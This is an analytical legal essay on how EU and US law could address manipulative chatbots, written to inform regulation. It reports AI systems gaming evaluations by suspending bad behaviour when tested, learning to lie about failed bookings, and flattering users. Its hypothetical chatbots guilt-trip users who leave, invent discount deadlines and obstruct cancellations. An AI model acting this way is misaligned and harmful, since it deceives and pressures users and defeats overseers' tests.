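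Before the invented companion app with 2 million daily users had any special farewell, a manager wanted more users to come back and chose next-day return as the measure of success. An engineer set up a program that uses a language model to generate new farewell styles, tests them on randomly chosen users and keeps whichever style brings more people back.

One night the program gives each of two styles to 100,000 users. In the first, the chatbot says goodnight. In the second, it says that it will be lonely until the user returns. The next day 40,000 people come back from the first group (40.0%) and 40,600 from the second (40.6%). The program checks whether chance could explain the gap:

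pooled return rate = 80,600 / 200,000 = 0.403

standard error = √(0.403 × 0.597 × 2 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022

z = (0.406 − 0.400) / 0.0022 ≈ 2.7

If the two styles worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 times in 1,000. The program adopts the second style for everyone, and no employee reads either message. Across 2 million users, the best estimate is 12,000 extra returns a day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3,400 to 20,600.

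The manager and the engineer wanted people to return, but neither meant to make anyone feel guilty, and neither knew that the plea existed. The language model generated farewells on request, and the program compared two numbers. An authority that had to identify a person who chose the plea would be unable to do so.

On the Commission's reading, the authority could instead look at why the plea is still in use. The program kept it because it changed what people did, and would otherwise have dropped it. A plea in a single conversation might be incidental, but it is hard to call it incidental when it goes to 2 million people every night because it works.

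But the numbers alone do not show manipulation. A good joke, or a reminder that tomorrow's Spanish lesson is ready, might have raised the return rate just as much. Someone has to read the winning message to see what kind of influence it uses. The company could also argue that the result was luck, since a program that runs 200 tests on styles that make no difference will find about one gap this large. Repeating the test would help check whether the gap was due to chance.

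### Hallucinations and rewarded falsehoods

False statements raise a similar problem. A model can invent a fact by accident, and the Commission may excuse this if the provider has warned users and taken precautions. But the Commission also says that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance, whatever the provider intended. Developers may lack intent in both cases, so its absence doesn't show whether a false statement was an accident or learned deception.

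Williams and colleagues trained a simulated travel assistant that learned in this way to lie about failed bookings. A notice that AI can make mistakes would have been true, but calling the lie a hallucination would excuse behaviour that training had produced.

A better test would be whether the errors mostly favor the seller. If a shopping chatbot promises delivery dates that are too early about as often as too late, it is probably just unreliable. If nearly all its errors make the product sound better, something in its training or instructions probably encouraged them.

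Li and colleagues classify sycophancy as a form of hallucination. This is a reasonable description, since flattery and invented facts can both leave users with confident text that they shouldn't rely on. But it would be risky as a legal category, because a provider could then use the exclusion to cover flattery that its own reward signals had encouraged.

### The model maker, the app company and the user

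If the companion app runs on another firm's general-purpose model, the Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

The model maker controls the training. It must not release a system that is reasonably likely to manipulate people in a prohibited way, and the Commission expects it to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. It should also forbid such misuse in its terms. For some of the Act's other prohibitions, such as the one on emotion recognition at work, the Commission accepts that a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and contract terms, because the provider can't know where a customer will use the system. The Commission makes no similar allowance for manipulation, so a clause in the terms probably won't protect a model maker whose model readily produces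 messages pleading with users. If the model maker learns that a particular customer is misusing the model, it should act, but the Commission doesn't want it to monitor all its customers' activities.

Passing a safety test before release may not be enough either. The Commission warns of systems that learn to recognise an evaluation, suspend their undesired behaviour and resume it afterwards. It expects companies to keep checking systems for as long as they are in use.

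The app company controls the instructions and the test, and it chose next-day return as the measure. It is a deployer because it uses the model under its own authority, and it is probably also the companion's provider because it sells the companion under its own name. It may not bypass the model maker's safeguards. The engineer is not a deployer, because the Commission excludes employees who act under a company's control. If the company hired an outside agency to run the tests, it would still be the deployer as long as it kept responsibility and control.

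Other businesses in the chain might be liable too. Article 5 prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but does not name providers or deployers. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* concludes that the article applies to any entity that does one of these.

The deployer's obligations do not apply to personal, non-professional use, so they would not apply to the man who wanted his sister home for Christmas if he asked a chatbot to write her a guilt-inducing message. They could apply if he regularly earned money from such messages, or if he used the chatbot to defraud her, because the Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal. The provider keeps its own duties either way, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

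This division works best when one company makes a clearly bad choice. In the farewell example, the model maker may have trained its model to be warm, the app company may have asked only for variety, and the plea came from combining that warmth and variety with a test. The app company is still the better target, because it could have read the winning message with almost no effort.

### Showing that the technique caused the harm

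The causal links between technique, decision and harm need only be plausible or reasonably likely. The Commission says authorities should judge them by considering the circumstances, existing science and what is known about the system's real-life effects. Leiser expects proof of causation to remain "arduous", and it probably will for anyone outside the company. But the company in the example has evidence about causation, because it ran a randomised experiment on 200,000 people and kept the results.

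| What the authority has to connect | What the company's logs show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The plea and people's behaviour | About 600 more returns per 100,000 users | A repeat of the test, to rule out luck |
| The behaviour and an impaired decision | The wording of both farewells | Evidence that the plea worked through guilt or a false belief, not charm |
| The impaired decision and significant harm | Perhaps later hours of use and attempts to quit | A comparison that lasts long enough for harm to appear |

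The farewells were assigned at random, so differences in users' age, mood or loneliness are unlikely to explain the gap. A regulator studying the app from outside would have to compare users who differed in many ways besides the farewell they saw.

The logs don't show which users the plea influenced. Of the 40,600 who came back, about 40,000 would have done so anyway, so a randomly chosen one has about a 1.5% chance of being among the extra 600. (This assumes that the plea put nobody off. If it did, it drew in more than 600.) This uncertainty would be a serious problem for a user suing over their own loss. It matters less under Article 5, which covers distortion of a group's behaviour and does not require the effect to have fully materialised.

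The test also ended too soon to show harm, because the program switched everyone to the plea after one day and left no comparison group. If the company had kept a random group on the old farewell, it could have checked months later whether dependence was more common among users who got the plea. With 100,000 people in each group, even a rise in very heavy use from 1.0% to 1.2% would stand out (z about 4.3), whereas an academic study of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss it.

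Companies can still point to causes outside their control. The Commission says a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed because of events in their personal life that it doesn't know about and that happen outside their interactions with the system. This is often a good defence for a music app but a much weaker one for a companion chatbot, because users tell the chatbot about a divorce or redundancy and the company then holds that information in its logs.

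The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion on causation, but doesn't say in which direction. If opacity helped the defence, companies would have a reason not to keep records of their tests.

### What could replace intent

Since intent is hard to find, lawmakers could attach liability to something easier to inspect. The most radical option is to control what models learn about people. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposed banning behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data, including work on loss aversion, anchoring and framing. Skladany argues that developers can check a dataset before training more easily than they can anticipate every way around a safeguard on outputs. Developers would document what they had removed and disclose random samples of their data, and governments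 could pay hackers to look for banned material in finished models. Some medical, public health and educational tools would be exempt.

Skladany concedes that models might infer human weaknesses from ordinary communication. The farewell test makes this objection very strong, because the program needed only candidate messages and a count of how many people came back, without any theory of guilt. Novels and family emails contain plenty of guilt trips for a model to imitate. The ban would also make chatbots worse at explaining a pressure tactic to someone who has just faced one.

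Regulators could also ask whether the training objective rewards influence, the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* similarly calls for attention to the business incentives and design choices behind AI systems. An authority could establish what the objective rewards from documents, without having to prove what anyone intended, and the farewell program would plainly qualify. But the test would also cover a language course that rewards finished lessons and almost any shop that measures sales. It would miss a model that learned manipulative behavior from its training text without being rewarded for it. The test is therefore better as a reason to investigate than as a ground for liability.

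Lawmakers could instead regulate the reward signals. They might forbid companies to train companion chatbots on session length, or require them to test each new signal for manipulation before using it. Such rules would apply before anyone was harmed. But companies would need some other measure of success, and the obvious replacement, user satisfaction, can teach a model to flatter. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that changes that look beneficial separately can cause problems when combined, so approving signals one at a time would not be enough. The rules would also have to cover how messages are selected as well as how models are trained, because the farewell program never retrained the model.

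Liability could also begin when a company learns of the problem. Once a user, researcher or regulator had reported the plea, the company could no longer call it an accident if it let the plea continue. This is fair to companies that didn't foresee the result, but it gives them a reason not to look for problems. The app company wouldn't know about the plea as long as nobody there opened the test results. To prevent this, the law could treat a company as knowing whatever its own tests recorded, though users would still bear any harm that came before the first test or complaint. A company could also argue that a complaint about one generated message didn't give it notice of the next one, which was worded differently.

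American plaintiffs already use the concept of defective design against chatbot companies. It avoids the question of knowledge because the test is whether a safer design was reasonably available. The EU recently added a rule of this type to Article 5, for AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban covers providers who intend the system to produce such material. It also covers providers who lack reasonable and adequate safeguards when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely.

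Applying this to manipulation would be clearer than the present mixture of "purposefully" and "merely incidental". The plea is foreseeable because companion apps are known to produce such messages, and anyone with access to the app could check whether it is reproducible. A reasonable safeguard would be to have a person, or at least a separate model, review every message style that a program would keep because it increases use.

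The comparison has limits, because a reviewer can usually recognise a prohibited image by looking at it, whereas a message such as "I'll miss you" may be harmless to one user and hard for another to resist. There is also no settled state of the art for preventing manipulation, so companies might set their own standard. And the new rule still depends on purpose for deployers, since it covers them only if they use the system to produce the forbidden material. If lawmakers copied that part, a business that deployed someone else's companion chatbot could say it was trying to improve retention, and an authority would have to look for intent again.

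## Why rules written for interfaces fit generated content badly

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Regulators can usually enforce rules against them without investigating the designer's intent, because they can describe a prohibited design, such as a pre-ticked box, and compare it with a screenshot of the company's interface. This works well when every customer sees the same design, but a chatbot may word its messages differently for each customer.

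### How the interface rules work

If a practice is on the UCPD's blacklist, an authority doesn't have to show that it has any effect on the average consumer. Item 7, for example, bans falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. Authorities assess practices outside the list under the directive's general tests. Under the test for aggressive practices, they consider timing, persistence, and whether the trader puts disproportionate barriers in the way of ending a contract.

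Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a manipulative way, but it has no blacklist of specific practices. It allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on particular practices, including making one choice more prominent, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. An investigator can document all of these with screenshots. In December 2025, the Commission found X in breach of the article over its blue tick, which looked like proof of identity but was available to anyone who paid.

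Article 25 does not cover most chatbots because it binds only services that store information for users and spread it to the public, and a chatbot's replies normally go to one person. Its exception for practices covered by the UCPD or the GDPR also excludes most selling to consumers. The AI Act does little to fill the gap. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that customer service assistants have minimal obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative.

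Article 10 of the proposed DFA would extend much the same ban to every online trader, and a new part of the blacklist would ban ten designs outright. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says these include false impressions of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, lists pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, adds making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly trying to get people to reverse a decision. She welcomes the list because existing law often prohibited such designs already, but they still spread when regulators had to prove unfairness each time.

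The Commission could extend the list by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. Until now, only the legislature could change the blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts arguments over whether a new outright ban is an "essential element" of the law, which the EU treaties reserve for the legislature. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also happen offline.

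Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the DFA's digital fairness chapter. Any breach of that chapter would automatically count as unfair, so an authority relying on Article 10 would not need to prove separately that the trader lacked professional diligence.

### Amazon Prime and the cancellation screens

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon shows how much an authority can do with evidence from screens. The FTC sued in June 2023 under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. According to the complaint, customers could join Prime in one or two clicks, but cancelling online took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad",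 after Homer's epic about a long war.

Customers who tried to cancel through Iliad saw much the same pages, so the FTC could reproduce the pages, count the clicks and object to particular labels. In September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the statute by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms, which anyone could check from the order of the screens. Amazon settled later that month, soon after the trial began. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers. No court ruled on whether Iliad itself was unlawful.

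Amazon's settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, rules out the label "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and says that cancelling must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. If a company replaced its buttons with a chatbot, the rule about the label would mean little, but the cancellation requirement would apply unchanged.

### One cancellation, with buttons and with a chatbot

Suppose a fitness app charges €12 a month and a customer wants to cancel. In the old version of the app, the cancellation link is in small grey type at the bottom of the third settings page. It opens an offer of 40% off, with a ten-minute countdown that restarts on every visit. A bright button is labelled "Keep my progress", and a faint link below it reads "No, I don't care about my health".

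In the new version, the customer tells a chatbot that they want to cancel. It says it is sorry to hear that, asks what has changed, and praises the 31 workouts they have finished since March. When they mention a sore knee, it sends three messages about stretches. Then it says it has secured a 40% discount but can hold it only until the chat ends. When the customer asks again to cancel, it asks whether they really want to throw away so much progress. After eleven messages it cancels the subscription, unless the customer has already given up and paid for another month. No employee wrote these messages; the company only told the chatbot to be supportive and keep customers where possible.

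| Rule | Buttons | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD blacklist: false time limits | Broken, because the countdown restarts | Broken if the discount is still available tomorrow |
| UCPD: aggressive practices | Arguably broken by the hidden link | Arguably broken, but the authority needs the whole conversation |
| DSA, Article 25 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Proposed DFA, Article 10(1) | Probably broken | Probably broken, if the replies are part of the interface |
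| Proposed DFA blacklist: refusal as the wrong choice | Broken by the label about health | Possibly broken by the remark about lost progress, but not by the praise |
| Proposed DFA blacklist: repeated attempts to reverse a decision | Depends on whether the offer keeps returning | Probably broken |
| Proposed DFA: easy cancellation | Broken | Broken unless there is also an easy button |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Significant harm unlikely | Significant harm unlikely |
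| US subscription statute | Arguably not a simple way to cancel | Arguably not a simple way to cancel |

The invented deadline is the easiest part of the conversation to deal with. Item 7 of the UCPD's blacklist concerns a false statement, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot says "until the chat ends" or "while I still have it open". An authority can check whether customers get the same discount the next day. The company could avoid this rule by withdrawing the discount, but it could do the same with a countdown timer.

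The praise is harder to write a rule against because it is true. It would be ordinary encouragement in another conversation, and it becomes an obstacle only because the chatbot gives it after the user asks to cancel and before acting on the request. Each of the questions that delay the cancellation is also reasonable by itself, so a rule about single messages would miss both the praise and the delay.

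Human sales staff have used these methods for years. In 2022, the internet phone company Vonage agreed to refund $100 million after the FTC accused it of obstructing cancellation, partly by making customers speak to a "retention agent". The FTC could object to Vonage forcing customers into the conversation at all, so it didn't need to classify what each agent said.

The DFA would allow a similar approach. Stanciuc reports that it would require a termination button for every online subscription, let people cancel in a few clicks and preserve their right to reach a human. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, people who responded to the Commission's consultation had asked for a right to deal with a person and not only a chatbot. If the fitness app's new button opened the same eleven-message chat, the company would probably break the anti-circumvention rule.

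Item 30 of the UCPD's 2005 blacklist describes a guilt trip that a human seller would use. It forbids a trader to tell consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that says it will be lonely does something very similar, but it has no job to lose and may not be asking the user to buy anything.

### Whether a generated sentence is part of the interface

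Article 10 protects the fitness app's customer only if the chatbot's replies belong to the "online interface". The DSA defines that term as any software, including websites and apps, and the EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities defines it similarly. The chatbot is plainly an interface under either definition, but it is less clear whether each sentence it generates is part of the interface or content that the interface displays.

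The company would argue that these laws are about design. The DSA's preamble refers to an interface's "structure, design or functionalities", and the company could say that if every sentence on a screen counted as design, so would the articles in a newspaper's app. The authority could answer that a button's label is also a sentence, and nobody doubts that it is part of the design. Articles 10 and 25 also apply to how a company *operates* its interface, which could include letting a model write the replies.

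A sensible compromise would be to treat generated text as part of the interface when people must go through it to make or carry out a choice. This would cover the fitness chatbot, which has replaced the cancellation page, but not a chatbot's opinion on tax policy. The companion's plea is a borderline case because it appears just as the user is leaving, but the user can close the app without answering. If a court decided that the plea was content, an authority could still use the general tests on unfair practices, which apply to what traders say as well as to their interfaces.

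The DFA's rules on AI agents deal with a different kind of conversation. Dolejš explains that Articles 26 and 27 cover software that makes contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to approve every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. The trader offering the agent would have to confirm that choice in a lasting form and let the consumer change it at any time. Before asking for approval, an agent would have to give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. The rules could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed instructions, because their definition of an agent doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI.

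An authority can inspect these settings and notices like any other screen. But an agent might show the right price and still persuade its owner to approve an unnecessary purchase. The authority would then have to fall back on Article 10, and it is uncertain how that article applies to generated text. The agent rules do not help the fitness app's customer, because that app's chatbot acts for the seller.

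### What a screenshot misses

The customer can take screenshots of a chat too, but these would be good evidence only of what happened to that customer, and poor evidence of what happens to anyone else. A chatbot usually chooses each next word partly at random, so the same request to cancel may be granted immediately one time and lead to a long discussion the next. The chatbot also adapts to what it knows about the person, for example by suggesting stretches to someone who mentions a sore knee or offering a discount to someone who mentions money.

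*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* contrasts static interface elements with chatbots, which can change their arguments from one turn to the next. It introduces a tool that labels replies with any of 17 tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. The tool also tracks these tactics across the conversation, since small manipulative cues can build up over repeated exchanges. In the fitness chat, labeling the message about the 31 workouts "flattery" would be accurate but wouldn't show the delay.

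A company can also change a chatbot's wording easily. When the same researchers interviewed 12 people about an early version of the tool, the manipulation was often so obvious that the labels told participants little they didn't know. The researchers changed the chatbot's instructions to make it subtler for the main experiment. A company told not to use a particular phrase could do the same and still aim to keep customers. It wouldn't need to do this deliberately, because a program that tests farewell messages would find the nearest permitted wording that still worked.

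Updates also make chatbots harder to investigate. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, before most authorities could have opened a case. A company can also change how a chatbot responds without changing the model, by altering its instructions, the information it receives or the rules for choosing between replies. Websites change too, but an authority that has the old screens knows what customers saw. With an old chatbot model, it would still have to generate new conversations and could not be sure of reproducing the one in a complaint.

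Models can also generate the interface itself. In a 2024 experiment by Veronika Krauß and co-authors, 20 people used ChatGPT to build parts of a web shop and then asked in neutral terms for changes that would help the business, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 pages contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five per page. An authority could compare such a page with a list if the shop showed everyone the same page. If the shop generated a new page for each visitor, the authority would have the same trouble as with chat.

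### How many conversations an audit needs

An authority that can't capture one standard conversation has to take a sample. Suppose a chatbot does something forbidden in a share *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs that figure to be no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

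If the chatbot invents a deadline in 0.5% of cancellation chats, this gives 2.9957 / 0.0050125, which rounds up to 598 conversations. The last column of the table applies each rate to a service with a million relevant conversations a day.

| How often it happens | Conversations needed to see one case | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5,000 |
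| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

The bottom row matters most for targeted manipulation. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to treat a vulnerable 2% of users differently. If the fitness chatbot invented deadlines for only 2% of customers, and in only 0.5% of their conversations, invented deadlines would appear in 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.01% of all conversations. An auditor sampling customers at random would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

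A language model can play the customer, so at ten cents per conversation the whole sample would cost only about $3,000. If the auditor knew which customers to imitate, 598 conversations would be enough. If there were 50 equally common types of customer and the auditor didn't know which to imitate, testing each type 598 times would take 29,900 conversations, almost as many as random sampling. Some types would also be very hard to imitate, because a new test account doesn't have months of workouts, late-night messages or missed payments for the chatbot to use.

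One case of manipulation doesn't prove much, because the company would call it an accident, and the European Commission might accept that under the AI Act if the company had taken suitable precautions. To estimate a manipulation rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would need about 19,000 conversations. The company would also have to leave the system unchanged during the test, or the auditor would be averaging results from different versions of the chatbot.

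Somebody then has to read the conversations. Suppose a language model does this and correctly classifies 95% of the conversations that contain an invented deadline and 95% of those that don't. Among 598 conversations, it should find nearly all of the 3 real cases but also wrongly flag about 30 others. Among 29,956 conversations containing the same 3 real cases, it should wrongly flag about 1,500. People can check 33 flags in an afternoon, but 1,500 would take weeks.

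### Benchmarks for dark patterns in chatbots

Researchers have begun to build standard tests for this behaviour. The best known is *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and co-authors. Its 660 prompts test for six behaviours: favouring the developer's own brand, encouraging attachment to keep users, flattery, pretending to be human, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked only to rephrase or summarise it. The team gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies and used three language models to judge the answers.

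The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the answers on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and flattery the least common, at 13%. The team wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the figures don't estimate how often ordinary users meet them. The models are also old now. The differences between models are more useful because they show that developers can reduce such behaviour, although a model may do better because its developer trained it against similar prompts.

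*DarkBench* also stretches the term "dark pattern" to cover harmful content, which may be dangerous without steering the user towards anything, and summaries that change a text's meaning, which may be careless without benefiting the company. Its prompts each ask for a single answer, so the benchmark could detect a chatbot claiming human feelings but not one that spends eleven messages avoiding a user's request to cancel.

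Later tests address narrower questions. *INTIMA* (2025), by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and co-authors, uses 368 prompts to test whether chatbots encourage companionship or keep some distance. All four models tested encouraged it far more often than they set boundaries. *HumaneBench* (2025) tested about 15 models in 800 situations under ordinary instructions, instructions to put users' wellbeing first, and instructions to disregard it. About two thirds of the models became actively harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. This is a reason not to certify a model by itself, since the app company's instructions may matter as much as the model's training.

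Another benchmark, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), tests how well models judge manipulation. On its 401 expert-labelled examples, models scored between 65% and 90% at recognising it. They did worst on responses that undermine a person's autonomy, the kind that matters most here. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that their judge was reliable on clear examples but not on difficult ones. In *DarkBench*, the judging models also came from three of the five companies whose models were being tested, so a judge might have favoured answers that resembled its own.

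A benchmark score is therefore useful for deciding which chatbots to investigate, but it is weak evidence that a particular company broke the law. The evidence would be much stronger if the benchmark tested the finished app, used long conversations and had people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers. Publishing every prompt would make the results easier to verify, but it would also make it easier for companies to train their chatbots to pass, so a regulator would probably have to keep some prompts secret.

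### General clauses, outcomes and statistical limits

Some blacklist entries would also work for chatbots. "Do not state a false deadline" applies to any wording, because an authority can check the statement against what the company offered. "After a request to cancel, do not ask more than once whether the person is sure" also works, because someone can count the questions. Entries that depend on tone, such as presenting refusal as the wrong choice, are more open to dispute. EDRi (2026), the network that Domínguez de Olazábal advises, proposed banning "emotionally manipulative framing", but people would dispute the meaning of that phrase in a list just as they would in a general clause. If the Commission uses delegated acts to adapt the blacklist to chatbots, it should favour entries that someone can check in a transcript.

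A general clause covers new methods without an amendment. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposal keeps the UCPD's general clause for this reason, alongside the longer blacklist, and the DSA Observatory also wanted both a broad standard of care and a list. However, investigations under a general clause take longer, and companies have less certainty. With generated conversations, an authority would also have to decide whether to judge one exchange or the system that produced thousands of them. Judging the system is more sensible, since a company can't approve every sentence but can decide how to test the chatbot and what to do with the results.

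The United Kingdom already leans that way. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published non-binding guidance on AI agents. According to the law firm Cripps, the CMA expects businesses to build consumer law into their systems, monitor and test what the systems produce, and fix problems promptly. UK regulators also name engagement-driven dark patterns as a risk of such agents, and according to Reed Smith, another law firm, existing consumer law applies whether a human or an AI carries out the conduct. The company is better placed to run the tests because it can search all its cancellation chats, including those with the vulnerable 2%, whereas an outside auditor has to guess whom to imitate. EDRi would go further and require companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests. But a company that writes its own test has a reason to make it easy, so authorities would need to see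 the logs as well as the results.

For cancellations, an outcome standard is better than either a list or a general clause. A regulator could require companies to complete a cancellation within two minutes of a clear request, then check how long customers waited. This would cover any delay, whether the chatbot used praise, questions about their health or a tactic the regulator had not anticipated. The regulator should measure time and effort rather than the share of people who leave, since some customers will sensibly stay for a lower price. It would also have to check how the company identifies a clear request, because otherwise a company could appear to comply when its chatbot had failed to recognize requests to cancel.

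Regulators could also set a statistical limit, for example that a chatbot may invent a deadline in no more than 1% of cancellation chats. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 chats. A chatbot at the limit would produce about 10 cases, though the number would vary by chance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 1%, the auditor would need to find at least 16 cases. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the auditor could find no more than 4. Any result from 5 to 15 would be inconclusive. A company whose chatbot had a true rate of 1.5% would therefore avoid a finding against it more than half the time.

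A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty, but a limit would still seem to permit some deception, and the law does not normally let a shop lie to one customer in a hundred. A company could also meet an average limit even if all the lies went to the same vulnerable people. A regulator would therefore do better to keep the ban on each false statement and use the limit as a trigger for investigation, with separate figures for groups at particular risk.

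An outcome standard needs a result that everyone can recognise, and many conversations don't have one. The fitness app's customer wanted to cancel, so a regulator can measure how long the company delayed them. Someone talking to a companion chatbot may want to leave, to stay, or both, and a two-minute limit on goodbyes would interrupt people who had thought of something else to say. Lawmakers have more often tried to specify what companion chatbots may not say or do.

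## Laws that list forbidden chatbot behaviour, and the free-speech objection

New York, California and China have each listed things that a companion chatbot may not do. A list saves an authority most of the work that a general test requires. To act against the companion's plea, the authority would mainly have to show that the chatbot pleaded with someone the law protects, not that the plea impaired anyone's judgement, caused an injury or served a purpose. In the American laws, that person is nearly always under 18, and even then the lists may conflict with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

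### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. That includes ChatGPT and AI homework tutors as well as apps sold as companions. The bill exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally.

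A company may not give a minor a chatbot that, at any point in a conversation, does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is a real or fictional human, is alive or has human emotions;
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them;
4. flatters the user or behaves sycophantically;
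5. raises the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct reply;
6. uses what the user said about their health, wellbeing or personal matters more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general adds by regulation;
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
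10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
11. pursues engagement at the expense of its own safety guardrails;
12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Under the bill, an output is deceptive if it has the capacity or tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. A company therefore cannot defend a misleading reply by arguing that most 15-year-olds would not have been deceived. This removes a difficulty that personalisation creates for the average-consumer test.

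The age rule also affects adults, because an adult who refuses an age check gets the children's version. A company may provide the listed features only if it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and does not know the user to be a minor. Until the attorney general's regulations apply, a company may accept a user's own statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. The company must offer more than one method of checking, including one that works without government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must normally delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards.

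Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group that supported the bill, credits Attorney General Letitia James with helping to write it. The attorney general's office will also enforce the law and can add to the list.

### California and the other states

The earlier American laws on companion chatbots were much more modest. New York's first, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) summarises, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users that the companion is not human. California's SB 243, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has the same core requirements. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures against sexual images and, every three hours, to remind users they know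 are minors to take a break. It does not forbid a chatbot from saying it will be lonely.

The California legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. He objected that its restrictions were so broad that they could ban minors from using these products altogether.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law". According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), it is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen behaviours towards children. A chatbot should not:

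- discourage a child from taking breaks, or suggest that they need to return frequently;
- claim to be sentient, human or capable of emotion;
- ask for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going;
- express or simulate romantic interest;
- claim to understand the child through a special relationship;
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- use praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

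The other seven mostly concern self-harm, health advice, sexual material, advertising and secrecy. By default, SB 1119 also stops a child's chatbot from building up a memory of past conversations or sending push notifications, and limits use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings, even for a 17-year-old.

The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems marketed specifically for emotional support. The legal definition is wider because it depends on whether a system is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. ChatGPT arguably meets this definition. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

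SB 1119 deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion has no start date of its own, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. On the text alone, these laws will protect children in California less in the first half of 2027 than they do now.

*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that the differences among the twelve states' laws are raising concern about a legal patchwork. The laws have requirements for notices and crisis protocols in common. The table shows which of six leading laws go further.

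| Law | In force | Does it address manipulation or engagement tactics? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 companion law | Since November 2025 | No |
| California, SB 243 | Since January 2026 | No, apart from break reminders for known minors |
| Washington, HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Yes, for minors; examples include feigning loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | From January 2027 | Yes, for minors; examples include rewards at unpredictable intervals |
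| New York, S9051B | From January 2027 | Yes, for minors and anyone whose age the company has not checked |
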